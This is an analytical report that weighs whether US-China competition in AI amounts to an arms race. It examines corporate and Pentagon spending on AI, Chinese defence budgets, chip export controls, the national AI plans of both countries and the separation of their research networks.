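AI developers are under similar pressure. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that models lose their value because rivals release better ones. The paper weights each rival's improvement by that rival's share of revenue. If American competitors had 45% of revenue and Chinese competitors 5%, and all improved at the same rate, the American ones would cause nine tenths of the loss in value. Domestic competitors would then be a much bigger threat to an American developer than Chinese ones, at least commercially.

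Alibaba also gives commercial reasons for its higher spending: strong and accelerating customer demand, more expensive components, the extra processors that AI agents need and the timing of purchases, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). 饶 (2026) reports in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* that revenue from Alibaba's AI products had at least doubled year on year for 13 quarters in a row. Eddie Wu, the chief executive, has argued that spending has to come first in this business and will probably pay for itself within three years.

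Tencent fits this account less well. The part of its business that includes cloud computing grew by only 9.4% in the quarter when its capital expenditure rose more than sixfold. It may have been preparing for future demand, catching up with Alibaba or buying equipment before the United States tightened its rules, but the figures cannot show which.

These explanations all come from executives addressing investors, who want to hear about revenue, so they would probably stress commercial motives even if they had others. Failing to mention China on an earnings call is therefore weaker evidence than mentioning it would have been. Still, the commercial explanation fits the American figures on which companies' investment moves together, which makes it more credible than the executives' statements alone would.

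### Which explanation fits best

The explanation that best fits American spending is rivalry among domestic firms combined with a common cause, the fast growth of demand for AI. The support is moderate and comes from the companies' joint increases in spending, the exception of Apple, and what executives tell investors. Rivalry and demand are difficult to separate because growing demand makes the customers worth competing for. There is hardly any evidence that Chinese spending drives American spending, although Mark Casey, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, expects strong rivals to push AI developers to move faster and says many leading laboratories now use techniques from DeepSeek.

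Customer demand is again the best-supported cause of Chinese spending, though this is less certain because demand doesn't explain Tencent's jump. The two countries also seem to want different things from AI. CSIS describes American investment as a bet on very advanced models, and Chinese investment as spread over manufacturing and consumer products that should bring returns sooner. Brookings similarly finds Chinese policymakers more concerned with efficient models and wide adoption than with a race to AGI. A country with these aims has less reason to match American spending on data centres. However, some in China do want to match it. The commentary in Caixin Global calls for state-backed finance to help China urgently catch up in AI capital expenditure.

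Diffusion explains more about research than about spending. Chinese AI inventors cite American patents more intensively than American inventors cite Chinese ones, according to SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) finds that in the 1990s and 2000s, Chinese researchers generally took up topics later than American researchers did. Diffusion might also account for Hung's finding that American publication shares helped predict Chinese ones.

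There is little evidence that US and Chinese companies react to each other's spending, but the data series are too short to rule out even a fairly strong reaction. Commercial motives do not rule one out either. Kot (2025), in an Oxford thesis, argues that states respond competitively when they cannot tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones. So a data centre that Microsoft builds purely to keep its customers could still alarm the Chinese government. If so, the reaction might appear in state funding or military budgets well before it appeared in Alibaba's accounts.

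The November export rule may soon provide a better test than another year of growth. Wu told investors that Alibaba might reduce its long-term target for computing power because of changing rules. If other Chinese companies do the same, Chinese investment will slow for a reason other than weaker demand for AI, and any American companies that were reacting to China should eventually slow too. In October, before the rule, American companies were forecasting even higher spending for 2027. Their forecasts in early 2027 will be the first that could reflect the rule, but the Chinese slowdown may take longer to arrive because Wu still expects Alibaba's investment to peak between 2027 and mid-2028. American companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers abroad could also cut back because they have lost business, so a researcher would need to exclude that spending before treating a fall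 as a reaction to China.

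## The narrower question of military AI

Military AI is the fairest test of whether US-China competition is an arms race, because states are buying the technology to fight with. James Lewis of CEPA points out that the leading companies in civilian AI are not building weapons.

### Scharre's spending test

In his 2021 article *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre used Wallace's test for an arms race. Military spending must grow abnormally fast in two or more countries at once, because of their rivalry and not because of pressures at home. The countries must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely connected foreign and defence policies. Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met these last two conditions, but thought they did not meet the growth condition. Wallace considered growth of 4–5% a year after inflation normal and expected more than 10% in an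 arms race, sometimes as much as 20–25%.

Scharre relied on a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. When Rodriguez interviewed him in 2025, he put AI's share at roughly 1%. He described an "adoption competition", in which the armed forces that are better at adopting the technology gain the advantage.

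A small share does not rule out fast growth, though. If AI spending starts at 0.7% of a fixed defence budget and doubles every year at the expense of other programmes, it reaches 5.6% after three years. Wallace's test would not detect this growth, because total spending has not changed. A budget can also grow by 20% because of ships and pay rises alone. Total military spending and spending on AI therefore need separate checks.

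### What the Pentagon has asked for

American military spending now passes Wallace's growth test. According to the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026), the Pentagon's budget rose by 17% in fiscal year 2026, to $1,009.1 billion. For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon requested $1,450 billion, a further 44%. If inflation is 3%, the real increases are about 14% and 40%. But spending fell by about 5% in 2025, judging by the 2024 total in the Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025), so it does not yet meet Gibler and colleagues' requirement of three years of rapid growth.

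Two new funds account for most of the increase in spending on AI and drones. *Drone Dominance* would provide $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them, and the *AI Arsenal* would provide $46 billion for government-owned computing. Both are meant to last several years. They depended on Congress passing a separate budget bill, and Breaking Defense (2026) called relying on the bill a bet.

| | 2026 | 2027 request | Growth | Growth without the two new funds |
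|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Pentagon budget | $1,009.1 billion | $1,450.0 billion | 44% | 34% |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $13.4 billion (requested) | $54.0 billion | 303% | 10% |
| Defences against drones | $3.9 billion | $20.6 billion | 424% | 59% |

Spending on autonomous systems would either quadruple or grow more slowly than the rest of the budget, depending on how a researcher counts one fund. Neither estimate is quite right. If the Pentagon spent the fund's $39.2 billion for autonomous systems evenly over four years, the 2027 total would be $24.6 billion, an 84% increase, which would still be far above any threshold for an arms race.

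Autonomous systems would rise from 1.4% of the Pentagon's request in 2026 to 3.7% in 2027, but would fall to 1.1% without the new funds. The Pentagon also requested $58.5 billion, or 4% of the total, for AI and the command networks that connect its forces. Excluding the AI Arsenal leaves $12.5 billion, or 0.9% of the rest of the budget, which is about the share Scharre gave.

No growth rate is available for AI as a whole. At the Department of Defense's *Background Briefing on FY 2026 Defense Budget*, a reporter asked for the AI totals for 2025 and 2026. The official gave only the $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, which the Pentagon was listing separately for the first time. The Navy did provide a comparison with 2025. Its spending on autonomous systems was due to rise by $2.2 billion, or 71%, to $5.3 billion.

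These categories fit AI loosely. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, shows how scattered the money is, and some of it buys drones that people fly by remote control. Only $1.2 billion of the $13.4 billion requested was for the software and other technology that lets the systems work together. But the budget also leaves out much of the cost of the AI the Pentagon uses, because companies have already paid to develop the commercial models it gives its staff.

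### The Chinese side

Chinese military AI spending is much harder to measure. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used published contracts to estimate that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That was about 0.9% of China's official defence budget, close to the American share at the time. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because the American one covers research and development while the Chinese one covers equipment. The Chinese estimate also misses secret contracts, and because it covers a single year, it cannot show whether spending is growing.

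China's official defence budget grew by 7.2% in each year from 2023 to 2025, which is above Wallace's normal range but below his level for an arms race. The official figure leaves out some military spending, so the true growth rate could differ. If the official rate is accurate, only the United States has reached that level, and Wallace requires both countries to reach it at once.

Such steady Chinese growth also poorly explains a sudden American jump. American spending fell by 5%, then rose by 17%, and would rise by 44% under the latest request, while China's official growth rate hardly changed. In Richardson's model, a steady build-up by one country produces a fairly smooth response from the other. Something else, such as a new president or a new war, must at least have affected the timing.

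### Whom the Pentagon is arming against

American defence officials name China as a reason for their spending. In 2021, a national commission on AI chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon AI spending, according to Transformer. In 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, as a way to overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. The Pentagon's *DoD FY2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* cites China's "unprecedented military buildup" as a reason for extra money.

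Replicator, probably the best example of an American reaction, responded to China's forces as a whole, not to Chinese AI in particular. That still fits the definition of an arms race, since rivals need not buy the same thing. But a regression of American AI spending on Chinese AI spending would miss this reaction, because Chinese ships would not appear in the data.

Officials gave more varied reasons for the 2027 request. In the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), they cite lessons from recent conflicts to justify buying small drones in bulk. A budget document quoted by MeriTalk attributes the drone threat to "near-peer competitors, rogue states, and non-state actors". Officials introduce the AI Arsenal with the words "To win the AI arms race", but they justify it in detail by arguing that buying processors in scattered clusters wastes money. They name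 no Chinese AI programme in either passage. Their reasons for requesting another $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence" are classified, so the public record may understate how much they are reacting to China.

The Pentagon's dedicated fund for deterring China in the Pacific would grow by 17%, from $10 billion to $11.7 billion, much less than the whole budget would. But the fund leaves out anything commanders could easily move to another region, and that would include most drones.

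Similar weapons are weaker evidence than they seem that China and the United States are reacting to each other. China paraded uncrewed combat aircraft and large underwater drones in September 2025, and the United States is developing both. Each country may be reacting to the other, but both have also watched the war in Ukraine. American supply plans are better evidence. Drone Dominance includes $13.5 billion for leased depots, thousands of modular containers and commercial transport to keep drones supplied under attack. This looks more like preparation for war across an ocean than a lesson from Ukraine, though the Pentagon does not name the opponent.

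### Ukraine, Iran and interests at home

Hegseth gave Ukraine as the main reason for the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring American drone operations together. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he announced it on 30 September 2026 and said Ukraine had shown the need for a system built to adapt quickly. None of the remarks Vincent quotes mention China. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that the command would be the American military's twelfth combatant command. It would be responsible for both buying drones and using them in operations. The Pentagon wants to establish it by 1 October 2027 but needs Congress to pass legislation first.

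Countries outside the US-China rivalry have drawn similar lessons from Ukraine. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, calls Russia's 2022 invasion a major factor behind renewed interest in military AI. The European Union, Israel, South Korea and Britain are all building up their own industries. By some estimates, venture-backed defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion from January to October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. Such similar moves by so many countries probably have a common cause.

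The war with Iran probably affected what the Pentagon asked for more than how much money it asked for. President Trump called for a $1.5 trillion military budget on 7 January 2026, in a statement that the Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026) reproduces. The war began seven weeks later, so it cannot explain that total. By April, however, the Department of the Air Force (2026) was telling Congress that its request addressed shortfalls the war had revealed.

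Domestic interests may be contributing too. Drone Dominance includes $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems and signal to manufacturers that demand will last. Hegseth also set up Project Meridian to identify the technologies the armed forces will need. Its directors include Elon Musk of SpaceX and Palmer Luckey of Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. Both men's companies could profit from the project's advice. Under Wallace's definition, growth from such pressures does not count towards an arms race.

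### Does military use explain who leads in AI?

Military AI might matter more than its budget suggests if it puts countries ahead in AI generally. Inkstick's *Deep Dive* describes a study in which Amâncio Jorge de Oliveira, Janina Onuki and Rodrigo Pedrosa Lyra concluded that it does. They used qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks for the combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. They scored the United States and China yes or no on five conditions: regulatory policy, government investment, a dynamic private sector, military integration and dependence on foreign chips. They found that government investment and military integration were decisive and the other three were not.

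The design cannot support that conclusion. Both countries are leaders in AI, so any condition they share will look necessary, even having nuclear weapons, and no other condition will. Five yes-or-no conditions allow 32 combinations, and two countries can fill only two of them. The results also depend heavily on individual scores. If the researchers had scored both countries as having a dynamic private sector, which companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek would justify, that condition would have looked necessary too.

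A better study would include countries that spend heavily on military AI without leading the field. The researchers suggest adding the European Union, Japan and India. Even then, the method would show what leaders have in common, but not whether one country's military spending causes the other's.

### How far the verdict differs from civilian AI

Military AI comes closer to an arms race than civilian AI does, but the evidence is almost all from the American side. Scharre's argument that spending is too small for an arms race is much weaker than in 2021. If the 2027 request is fully funded and its categories do not overlap, AI and autonomous systems will take nearly 8% of the Pentagon's budget. His argument that the competition does not meet the definition of an arms race holds up better, because nobody has shown that the two countries' military AI programmes are driving each other. The war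 in Ukraine is the best-supported explanation for the surge in drones, while rivalry with China explains more of the wider American build-up.

Neither country has accepted limits that would slow this spending. At a UN conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement. Experts have two years to write a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The Autonomous Warfare Command could therefore be operating a year before the text is due. An arms race would make countries reluctant to accept limits, but so would simply believing that the weapons are useful.

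China's next defence budget, due in March 2027, will be the first its officials have drawn up since the Pentagon published its $1,450 billion request. If the budget grows by well over 10%, and Chinese officials give American spending as the reason, the case for a military arms race will be much stronger. Another increase of about 7% would suggest that China is not responding to the American surge, at least not yet or not through its published budget.

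## Whether policy moves answer the other side's moves

Researchers may need years of spending figures to tell whether the United States and China are reacting to each other. Meanwhile, both governments leave dated records of their decisions, such as plans, export rules and licences. Researchers can examine these decisions one at a time for signs that the other country's move prompted them. Social scientists call this *process tracing*, which means following a decision through its stages to see whether the supposed cause influenced it.

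A researcher would start by listing each side's moves, including those that drew no response from the other. The researcher would then record when each move happened, what reason officials gave for it, whether the government had already planned it, and how it changed funding or rules.

Timing alone is weak evidence that one side is responding to the other. If Washington made four notable AI decisions a year at random times, the chance that at least one fell in the three months before any given Chinese decision would be about 63%. About six out of ten Chinese decisions would therefore look like quick replies to Washington even if Beijing were ignoring it.

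Earlier plans are more informative. If a government wrote one plan shortly before its rival's move and another shortly after, a researcher can compare them to look for the move's effect. The reasons a government gives for a policy help when they are specific, because a plan that copies or counters details of a particular foreign programme is hard to explain except as a response to it.

The starting date of a list of policy moves can decide which side seems to have moved first. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) notes that some people might date the competition from ChatGPT's release in 2022, and others from about 2014. That was when the Pentagon adopted its Third Offset strategy, which sought a technological lead to make up for Russian and Chinese military gains. China's 2017 AI plan looks like a reply if the list begins in 2014, but like the opening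 move if it begins in 2017.

The table covers the main moves since 2017. The two governments reacted to each other most clearly on chips. Their national AI plans came more from what each was already doing than from the other side's moves.

| Move | Rival's earlier move | Official reason | Already planned? | What changed | Evidence of reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's AI plan, July 2017 | American reports on AI, late 2016 | Foreign competition, growth, public services | Partly, in a May 2016 plan | Targets up to 2030 | Moderate, but may be imitation |
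| US chip controls, October 2022 | China's merging of civilian and military industry | China's military modernisation | Partly, through limits on named companies | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking tools | Strong |
| China's push to make its own chips, after 2022 | The October 2022 controls | Self-reliance | Yes, as a goal | A larger state chip fund | Moderate, for the pace |
| US licence rule for H20 chips, April 2025 | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | Risk of use in Chinese supercomputers | Unclear | Sales stopped | Moderate |
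| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 | American dominance in AI | Yes, by a January order | Federal policy on regulation, data centres and exports | Weak |
| China's AI Plus policy, August 2025 | The US Action Plan | Wider use of AI in the economy | Yes, since March 2024 | Adoption targets for 2027 and 2030 | Weak |
| US approval of H20 and H200 sales, July and December 2025 | China's limits on rare-earth exports | Trade, revenue and Chinese reliance on American technology | No | China could buy better chips | Moderate for the H20, but towards loosening |

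### What prompted China's 2017 plan

On 20 July 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, released a plan to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan set targets for the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. Growing from each target to the next on time would take 20–22% a year. These targets measure industry size, so they don't show how much the state intended to spend.

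The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and said the major developed countries were adopting strategies to strengthen their competitiveness and security. It also hoped AI would support economic growth and improve services for an ageing population. It did not name the United States when it gave these reasons.

American policy probably did influence the plan. The Obama administration had published three reports on AI in late 2016, and a 2017 opinion article listed by CNAS was titled *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Elsa Kania, who helped translate the Chinese plan, told the New York Times that the American policies were "seemingly the impetus" for it. The Times reporters also found the plan remarkably similar to the American reports (*As China marches forward on artificial intelligence, US is silent*, in Business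 Standard).

But Chinese planning had begun before those reports. In May 2016 the government issued a three-year AI plan to carry out a 2015 policy on the internet economy. Its stated purpose, according to CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, was to encourage innovation and find new sources of growth. Wilson Center (2017) also lists a robotics plan from April 2016. The American reports may have made China more ambitious, but China can't have got the idea of an AI policy from them.

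Another possible trigger was AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Axios (2017) and CFR both describe China's experience with AlphaGo as a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that frightened the United States into the space race. But South Korea, an American ally, also announced a large AI fund within days of the match, which suggests that both countries were responding to the match itself.

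In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) found strong domestic motives for the plan. Rogier Creemers wrote that it was "not a moonshot", because it had many goals, including cheaper healthcare and better city transport, and gave little idea of how to reach them. Some passages were there only to satisfy parts of the bureaucracy. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought that the Ministry of Science and Technology had driven the plan, which gave the ministry a new AI office when it was losing influence. In the same analysis, Kania put more weight on rivalry and wrote that China's leaders saw AI as a core part of international competition.

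Chinese technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the Chinese government set targets, according to *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018). Six months after the plan came out, the experts quoted in Business Standard thought the Trump White House had done little in response.

### How the United States came to control chips

American limits on technology for China have changed with relations between the two countries for more than 70 years. Kot begins with the Korean War, when the United States imposed a total trade embargo on China that lasted until 1971. In the 1980s the United States wanted China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union and sold the Chinese torpedoes and artillery-locating radar. It stopped military sales after the Chinese army attacked protesters in June 1989, but trade in dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses,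 continued to grow.

American officials then tried to supply Chinese civilians without helping the Chinese military. Under rules from 1996, civilian buyers in China could import, without a licence, computers more than three times as powerful as those military buyers could. A 2007 rule confirmed the general policy of approving civilian uses and refusing anything that would directly and significantly help the military. In 2020 American exporters sent China $22.6 billion of dual-use goods subject to export controls, 97.9% of them without a licence.

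This policy depended on being able to tell civilian buyers from military ones, which Kot calls *distinguishability*. He argues that distinguishability declined under Xi Jinping because China's strategy of *military-civil fusion* brought private companies and universities into military research, and because the Communist Party tightened its control over business. American officials became less confident that a chip sold to a company would not reach the Chinese military.

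Kot tracks the change through the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that American exporters may not freely supply. The number of Chinese entries listed for military reasons rose from 132 in May 2019 to 712 in March 2025. Two thirds of the new Chinese entries in that period were listed for military reasons.

On 7 October 2022, the United States extended its restrictions from named organisations to all of China, requiring exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips, or the equipment for making them, to anyone there. The Commerce Department said the Chinese military had used supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. When it updated the rules a year later, it cited military-civil fusion directly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a framework that also limited exports to many third countries, partly to prevent them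 from passing chips on to China. The Trump administration withdrew it that May.

These controls are the best evidence in the table that the United States reacts to China. But in Kot's account, American officials reacted mainly to who might use Chinese technology, and much less to how much China was investing in it. Richardson's equations would not capture such a reaction, just as they did not capture India and Pakistan responding to each other's conduct.

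General hostility could also explain the controls. Kot concedes that officials who already see China as a threat may both restrict trade and assume that every Chinese company serves the army. His historical account gives this explanation some support. In the 1980s the United States was selling China weapons, so it hardly mattered whether a buyer was civilian or military. The distinction became important only after relations worsened.

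Official reasons can also be incomplete. The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 mainly for violating sanctions on Iran, but Kot writes that American officials also wanted concessions in trade talks. In another case, the Pentagon took the phone maker Xiaomi off a list of Chinese military companies after Xiaomi sued.

Kot studies how Americans saw China, so his thesis covers only one side of a possible arms race. He does cite Kania's finding that China modelled military-civil fusion, one source of American alarm, partly on the close ties between American companies and the Pentagon.

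### China's answer to the controls

China challenged the US chip export controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. From August 2023 it required licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals that chip makers use. Its main response, though, has been to build up its own industry because, according to Kot, it has few ways to damage the American AI industry.

In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Kyle Chan writes that US chip export controls slow Chinese AI companies in the short term by leaving them less compute to train large models. In the longer term, he writes, the controls encourage China to reproduce the entire chip supply chain at home, which he thinks no country has ever done. He doubts that a single Huawei chip will ever match Nvidia's best. Chinese engineers are instead connecting more chips together and looking for manufacturing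 methods that avoid the most advanced foreign machines.

China had wanted this independence long before 2022. The 2017 plan listed high-end chips among the country's weaknesses, and Creemers and colleagues noted that officials already considered reliance on foreign technology a security risk. So the controls could have affected only how fast China moved and how much it spent. R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, asks in the same Brookings discussion whether Xi would have found enough domestic support for such a costly effort without the controls, and says we may never know.

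The size of China's national chip fund can be used to check roughly whether China responded to the 2022 US export controls. The government set up the fund's first round in 2014 with 138.7 billion yuan, the second in 2019 with 204 billion and the third in May 2024 with 344 billion. The second round was 47% larger than the first, and the same increase would have made the third about 300 billion yuan. The remaining 44 billion, or 13% of the third round, is a crude estimate of what the controls added. Two earlier rounds are too few to establish a trend, and the second came after the United States had restricted Huawei, so its size may already reflect a response to those restrictions.

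### DeepSeek's R1 and the American response

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed close to the best American ones and seemed cheap to build. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, writes that the release reinforced the perception that China was rapidly outpacing the United States in AI innovation. If American companies were investing because of Chinese progress, they should have changed their plans after the release.

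Several announcements came soon after R1, but most had earlier origins. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate the day after R1's release, but builders had already been working on its first site in Texas for months. Microsoft had said on 3 January that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres that financial year. A week after R1's release, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised the model and said the company would bring some launches forward. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but it had promised in December to release it at the end of January. The launch may therefore not have been a reaction to R1, although Altman's remark and the timing suggest that it was.

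Investors initially expected DeepSeek's R1 to reduce spending because good models might need fewer chips, and Nvidia's shares fell by 17% on 27 January. American companies kept increasing their investment anyway. Meta reportedly set up teams to study DeepSeek's techniques, which is better evidence of a reaction, but it shows copying rather than a larger build-up.

The US government's response is easier to connect to DeepSeek. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier limits. Kot cites news reports that the restrictions may have been a response to alleged ties between DeepSeek's researchers and the Chinese military. He says there is little public evidence of such ties and describes the American approach as "better safe than sorry". He also notes that anyone can adapt an open model for any purpose,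 which makes it even harder to separate civilian from military use.

### The plans of 2025

The American AI Action Plan came out on 23 July 2025, six months after DeepSeek's R1. Its timing had little to do with China, because President Trump had ordered officials on 23 January to write a plan within 180 days. The same order replaced the Biden administration's AI policy, as Trump had promised during the 2024 campaign, before R1 existed.

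The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* criticises the plan's focus on winning because AI needs cooperation across sectors and cultures. Edelman doubts that the race explains most American policy. He told Brookings that the race seems more like a justification officials add afterwards, partly because appeals to competition work well in American politics. The timetable supports his view, though a government could choose a policy for domestic reasons and still make it more ambitious because of a rival.

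Three days after the American plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation at a conference in Shanghai. The timing is weak evidence of a reply, because the conference takes place every July and officials could hardly have prepared such a proposal in three days. In August the State Council published its AI Plus policy, which aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Li had announced AI Plus in March 2024. Both governments were mostly carrying out existing plans, and neither text depended on the other.

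### Selling chips to a rival

In July 2025, three months after stopping H20 sales to China, the United States told Nvidia it would allow them again. In December, Trump approved sales of the much more powerful H200. A government determined to outbuild China would be unlikely to let it buy some of the best AI chips in the world. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* therefore takes the repeated loosening as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. But Ganglani reports that in November 2026 the United States tightened the rules on chip sales to data centres in five other countries, so its policy has not moved steadily in either direction.

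American officials offered a competitive reason for the sales. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips to keep its developers "addicted" to American technology, while holding back the best ones. On this reading, Nvidia's sales take customers from Huawei and so slow the growth of China's chip industry.

Chan's account of the controls gives this argument some support. If cutting off supply encouraged China to build its own chips, restoring supply should make that less urgent. Chinese officials also seemed wary of relying on Nvidia, and on 31 July 2025 the internet regulator summoned the company to explain possible security risks in the H20. But the argument fits the H20 better than the H200, because a weakened chip like the H20 can win customers without giving China much computing power, while selling the H200 gave up more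 of the American lead.

Trade bargaining explains part of the change. In April 2025 China had responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths and the magnets made from them. Lutnick said the H20 sales were part of the deal over magnets. Here the United States reacted to China by loosening its controls. The US government also arranged to take a share of Nvidia's revenue from these sales, 15% for the H20 and 25% for the H200, which gave it a financial reason to approve them.

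Nvidia's chip sales to China are evidence against a steady American effort to keep China behind, though they may still have been a form of rivalry. If Washington mainly wants to keep China dependent on American chips, it is likely to let Nvidia sell better ones as Huawei's improve, so that Nvidia keeps its Chinese customers. If its main aim is trade, approvals are likely to follow Chinese concessions, whatever chips Huawei is making.

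### Whether the two countries want the same thing

According to the Ash Center's *The Determining Elements of the New Great Power Competition* (2024), the United States treats technological supremacy mainly as a matter of national security, while China sees it as a way to lead the world economy. The paper adds that China deliberately leaves military applications out of its strategic documents. In its 2017 AI plan, however, the State Council listed national defence among the uses of AI and called for civilian and military researchers to share their results.

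The most detailed comparison is *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* (Schmid, Lambach, Diehl and Reuter, 2025), which covers 34 strategy papers from the United States, China and the European Union. It examines four features of a technology race: whether one side's gain is the other's loss, who takes part, what motivates them, and what they take AI to be. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter summarise the study in German in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*.

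All three governments wavered between treating AI as a contest for relative advantage and treating it as something that could benefit everyone. Their documents describe networks of companies, universities and public bodies, whereas states in an arms race act as single units. Chinese papers emphasise coordination between ministries, provinces and leading companies, while American ones praise free markets. The documents cite economic goals and status as well as security. They occasionally mention AI weapons, such as the "killer bees" in one Chinese paper, but all three governments more often describe AI as a technology for the whole economy.

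The European papers offer a useful comparison because Europe is outside the US-China rivalry. If the EU also links AI to security and prosperity, the rivalry can't be the only reason that China and the United States do so. But the EU put more emphasis than the United States on cooperation and regulation, and less on leadership. The documents cited in the German summary date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT and the October 2022 US export controls. They are also public statements, which may differ from what governments funded.

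More recent evidence suggests that the two countries are pursuing different aims. Chan's *China is running multiple AI races*, published by Brookings, argues that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. In the Brookings discussion, Chan calls China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders take AI very seriously but do not see AGI as the main goal. They want AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. This fits Kahl's expectation that each country will lead in different areas.

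American chip controls may have caused some of this difference, since a company that can't buy enough chips has to compete on efficiency. But China was interested in adoption well before 2022. Its 2017 plan already covered manufacturing, medicine, cities and farming. The controls therefore explain China's concern with efficient models better than its concern with using AI throughout the economy.

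Some people in China also seem to have the same goal as American companies. Chan names two exceptions to his argument, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's Eddie Wu, who both talk about AGI. In September 2025 Wu described artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as the ultimate goal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites an NBC News report from the following month that such talk was spreading in China, but the paper concludes that China is not obviously racing towards superintelligence, at least in public. The government might publish much the same documents if it were racing in secret.

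Edelman also partly disagrees with Chan. He thinks politicians on both sides use the idea of a race for their own ends, but that it is "more baked into the dynamic in China". The 2017 plan supports him to some extent, since the State Council wanted a "first-mover advantage" and spoke of occupying the "commanding heights" of AI technology.

A Chinese focus on adoption might not reassure the United States either. Chan expects China to innovate faster in robots, autonomous vehicles and drones, all of which have military uses. Kot argues that American officials already struggle to tell Chinese civilian technology from military technology. If so, they could worry more about China putting AI into millions of machines than about it building a single very capable model.

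### Research networks that were already separating

The two countries' researchers were drawing apart well before most of these policy moves. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) uses almost two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 to measure how often researchers in each pair of countries wrote papers together and cited each other's work.

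Raw counts would be misleading, because large countries publish more papers. In 2021, for example, French researchers wrote 198 papers with Italians and 52 with Tunisians, but these made up about 5% of Italy's international collaborations and 15% of Tunisia's. Gallo and colleagues therefore compared the real network with randomised versions in which each country kept roughly the same number of collaborations and partners. They counted a link as weak if two countries collaborated less than the randomised versions would predict.

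American and Chinese researchers collaborated and cited each other less than random networks predict, and the gap widened between 2000 and 2021 even though the number of joint papers grew. Suppose the networks predict 1,000 joint papers in one year and 3,000 in a later year, while the real figures are 800 and 1,800. The number of joint papers has more than doubled, but it has fallen from 80% of the predicted level to 60%.

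The 2017 plan and the 2022 chip controls can't have started a separation that began in the 2000s. Policy may have added to it later. Between 2018 and 2022, for example, the US government used a programme called the China Initiative to investigate Chinese researchers working in America. The study only includes papers up to 2021, so it can't show whether the chip controls made any difference.

This kind of separation can happen without rivalry. Gallo and colleagues found that most of the largest producers of AI research were drawing apart from one another, even the most productive members of the European Union, which are allies with a shared research policy. As a country's own research community grows, its scientists may have less need for partners in other large countries. But Britain and Germany, the third and fourth largest producers, moved closer to the United States and away from China,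 so political alignment may still have influenced who worked with whom.

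## Whether race talk produces racing

Some people who reject the arms race label also fear that using it could start an arms race. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) warned early on that the arms race narrative misrepresents the risks of AI and adds new ones. The argument is that when American politicians and companies describe AI as a race, China looks more threatening, and the government changes its policy as a result. In this account, China notices and responds, and Americans then take the response as proof that the race was real from the start.

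Unlike a security dilemma, which starts with a state's actions, this chain starts with what people say, so it needs evidence that the words had an effect of their own.

| Link | Evidence it needs | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Race talk makes China look more threatening | People who hear race talk see a bigger threat than similar people who don't | Weak |
| The perceived threat changes American policy | Officials made decisions they would not have made without the talk | Moderate for chip controls, weak elsewhere |
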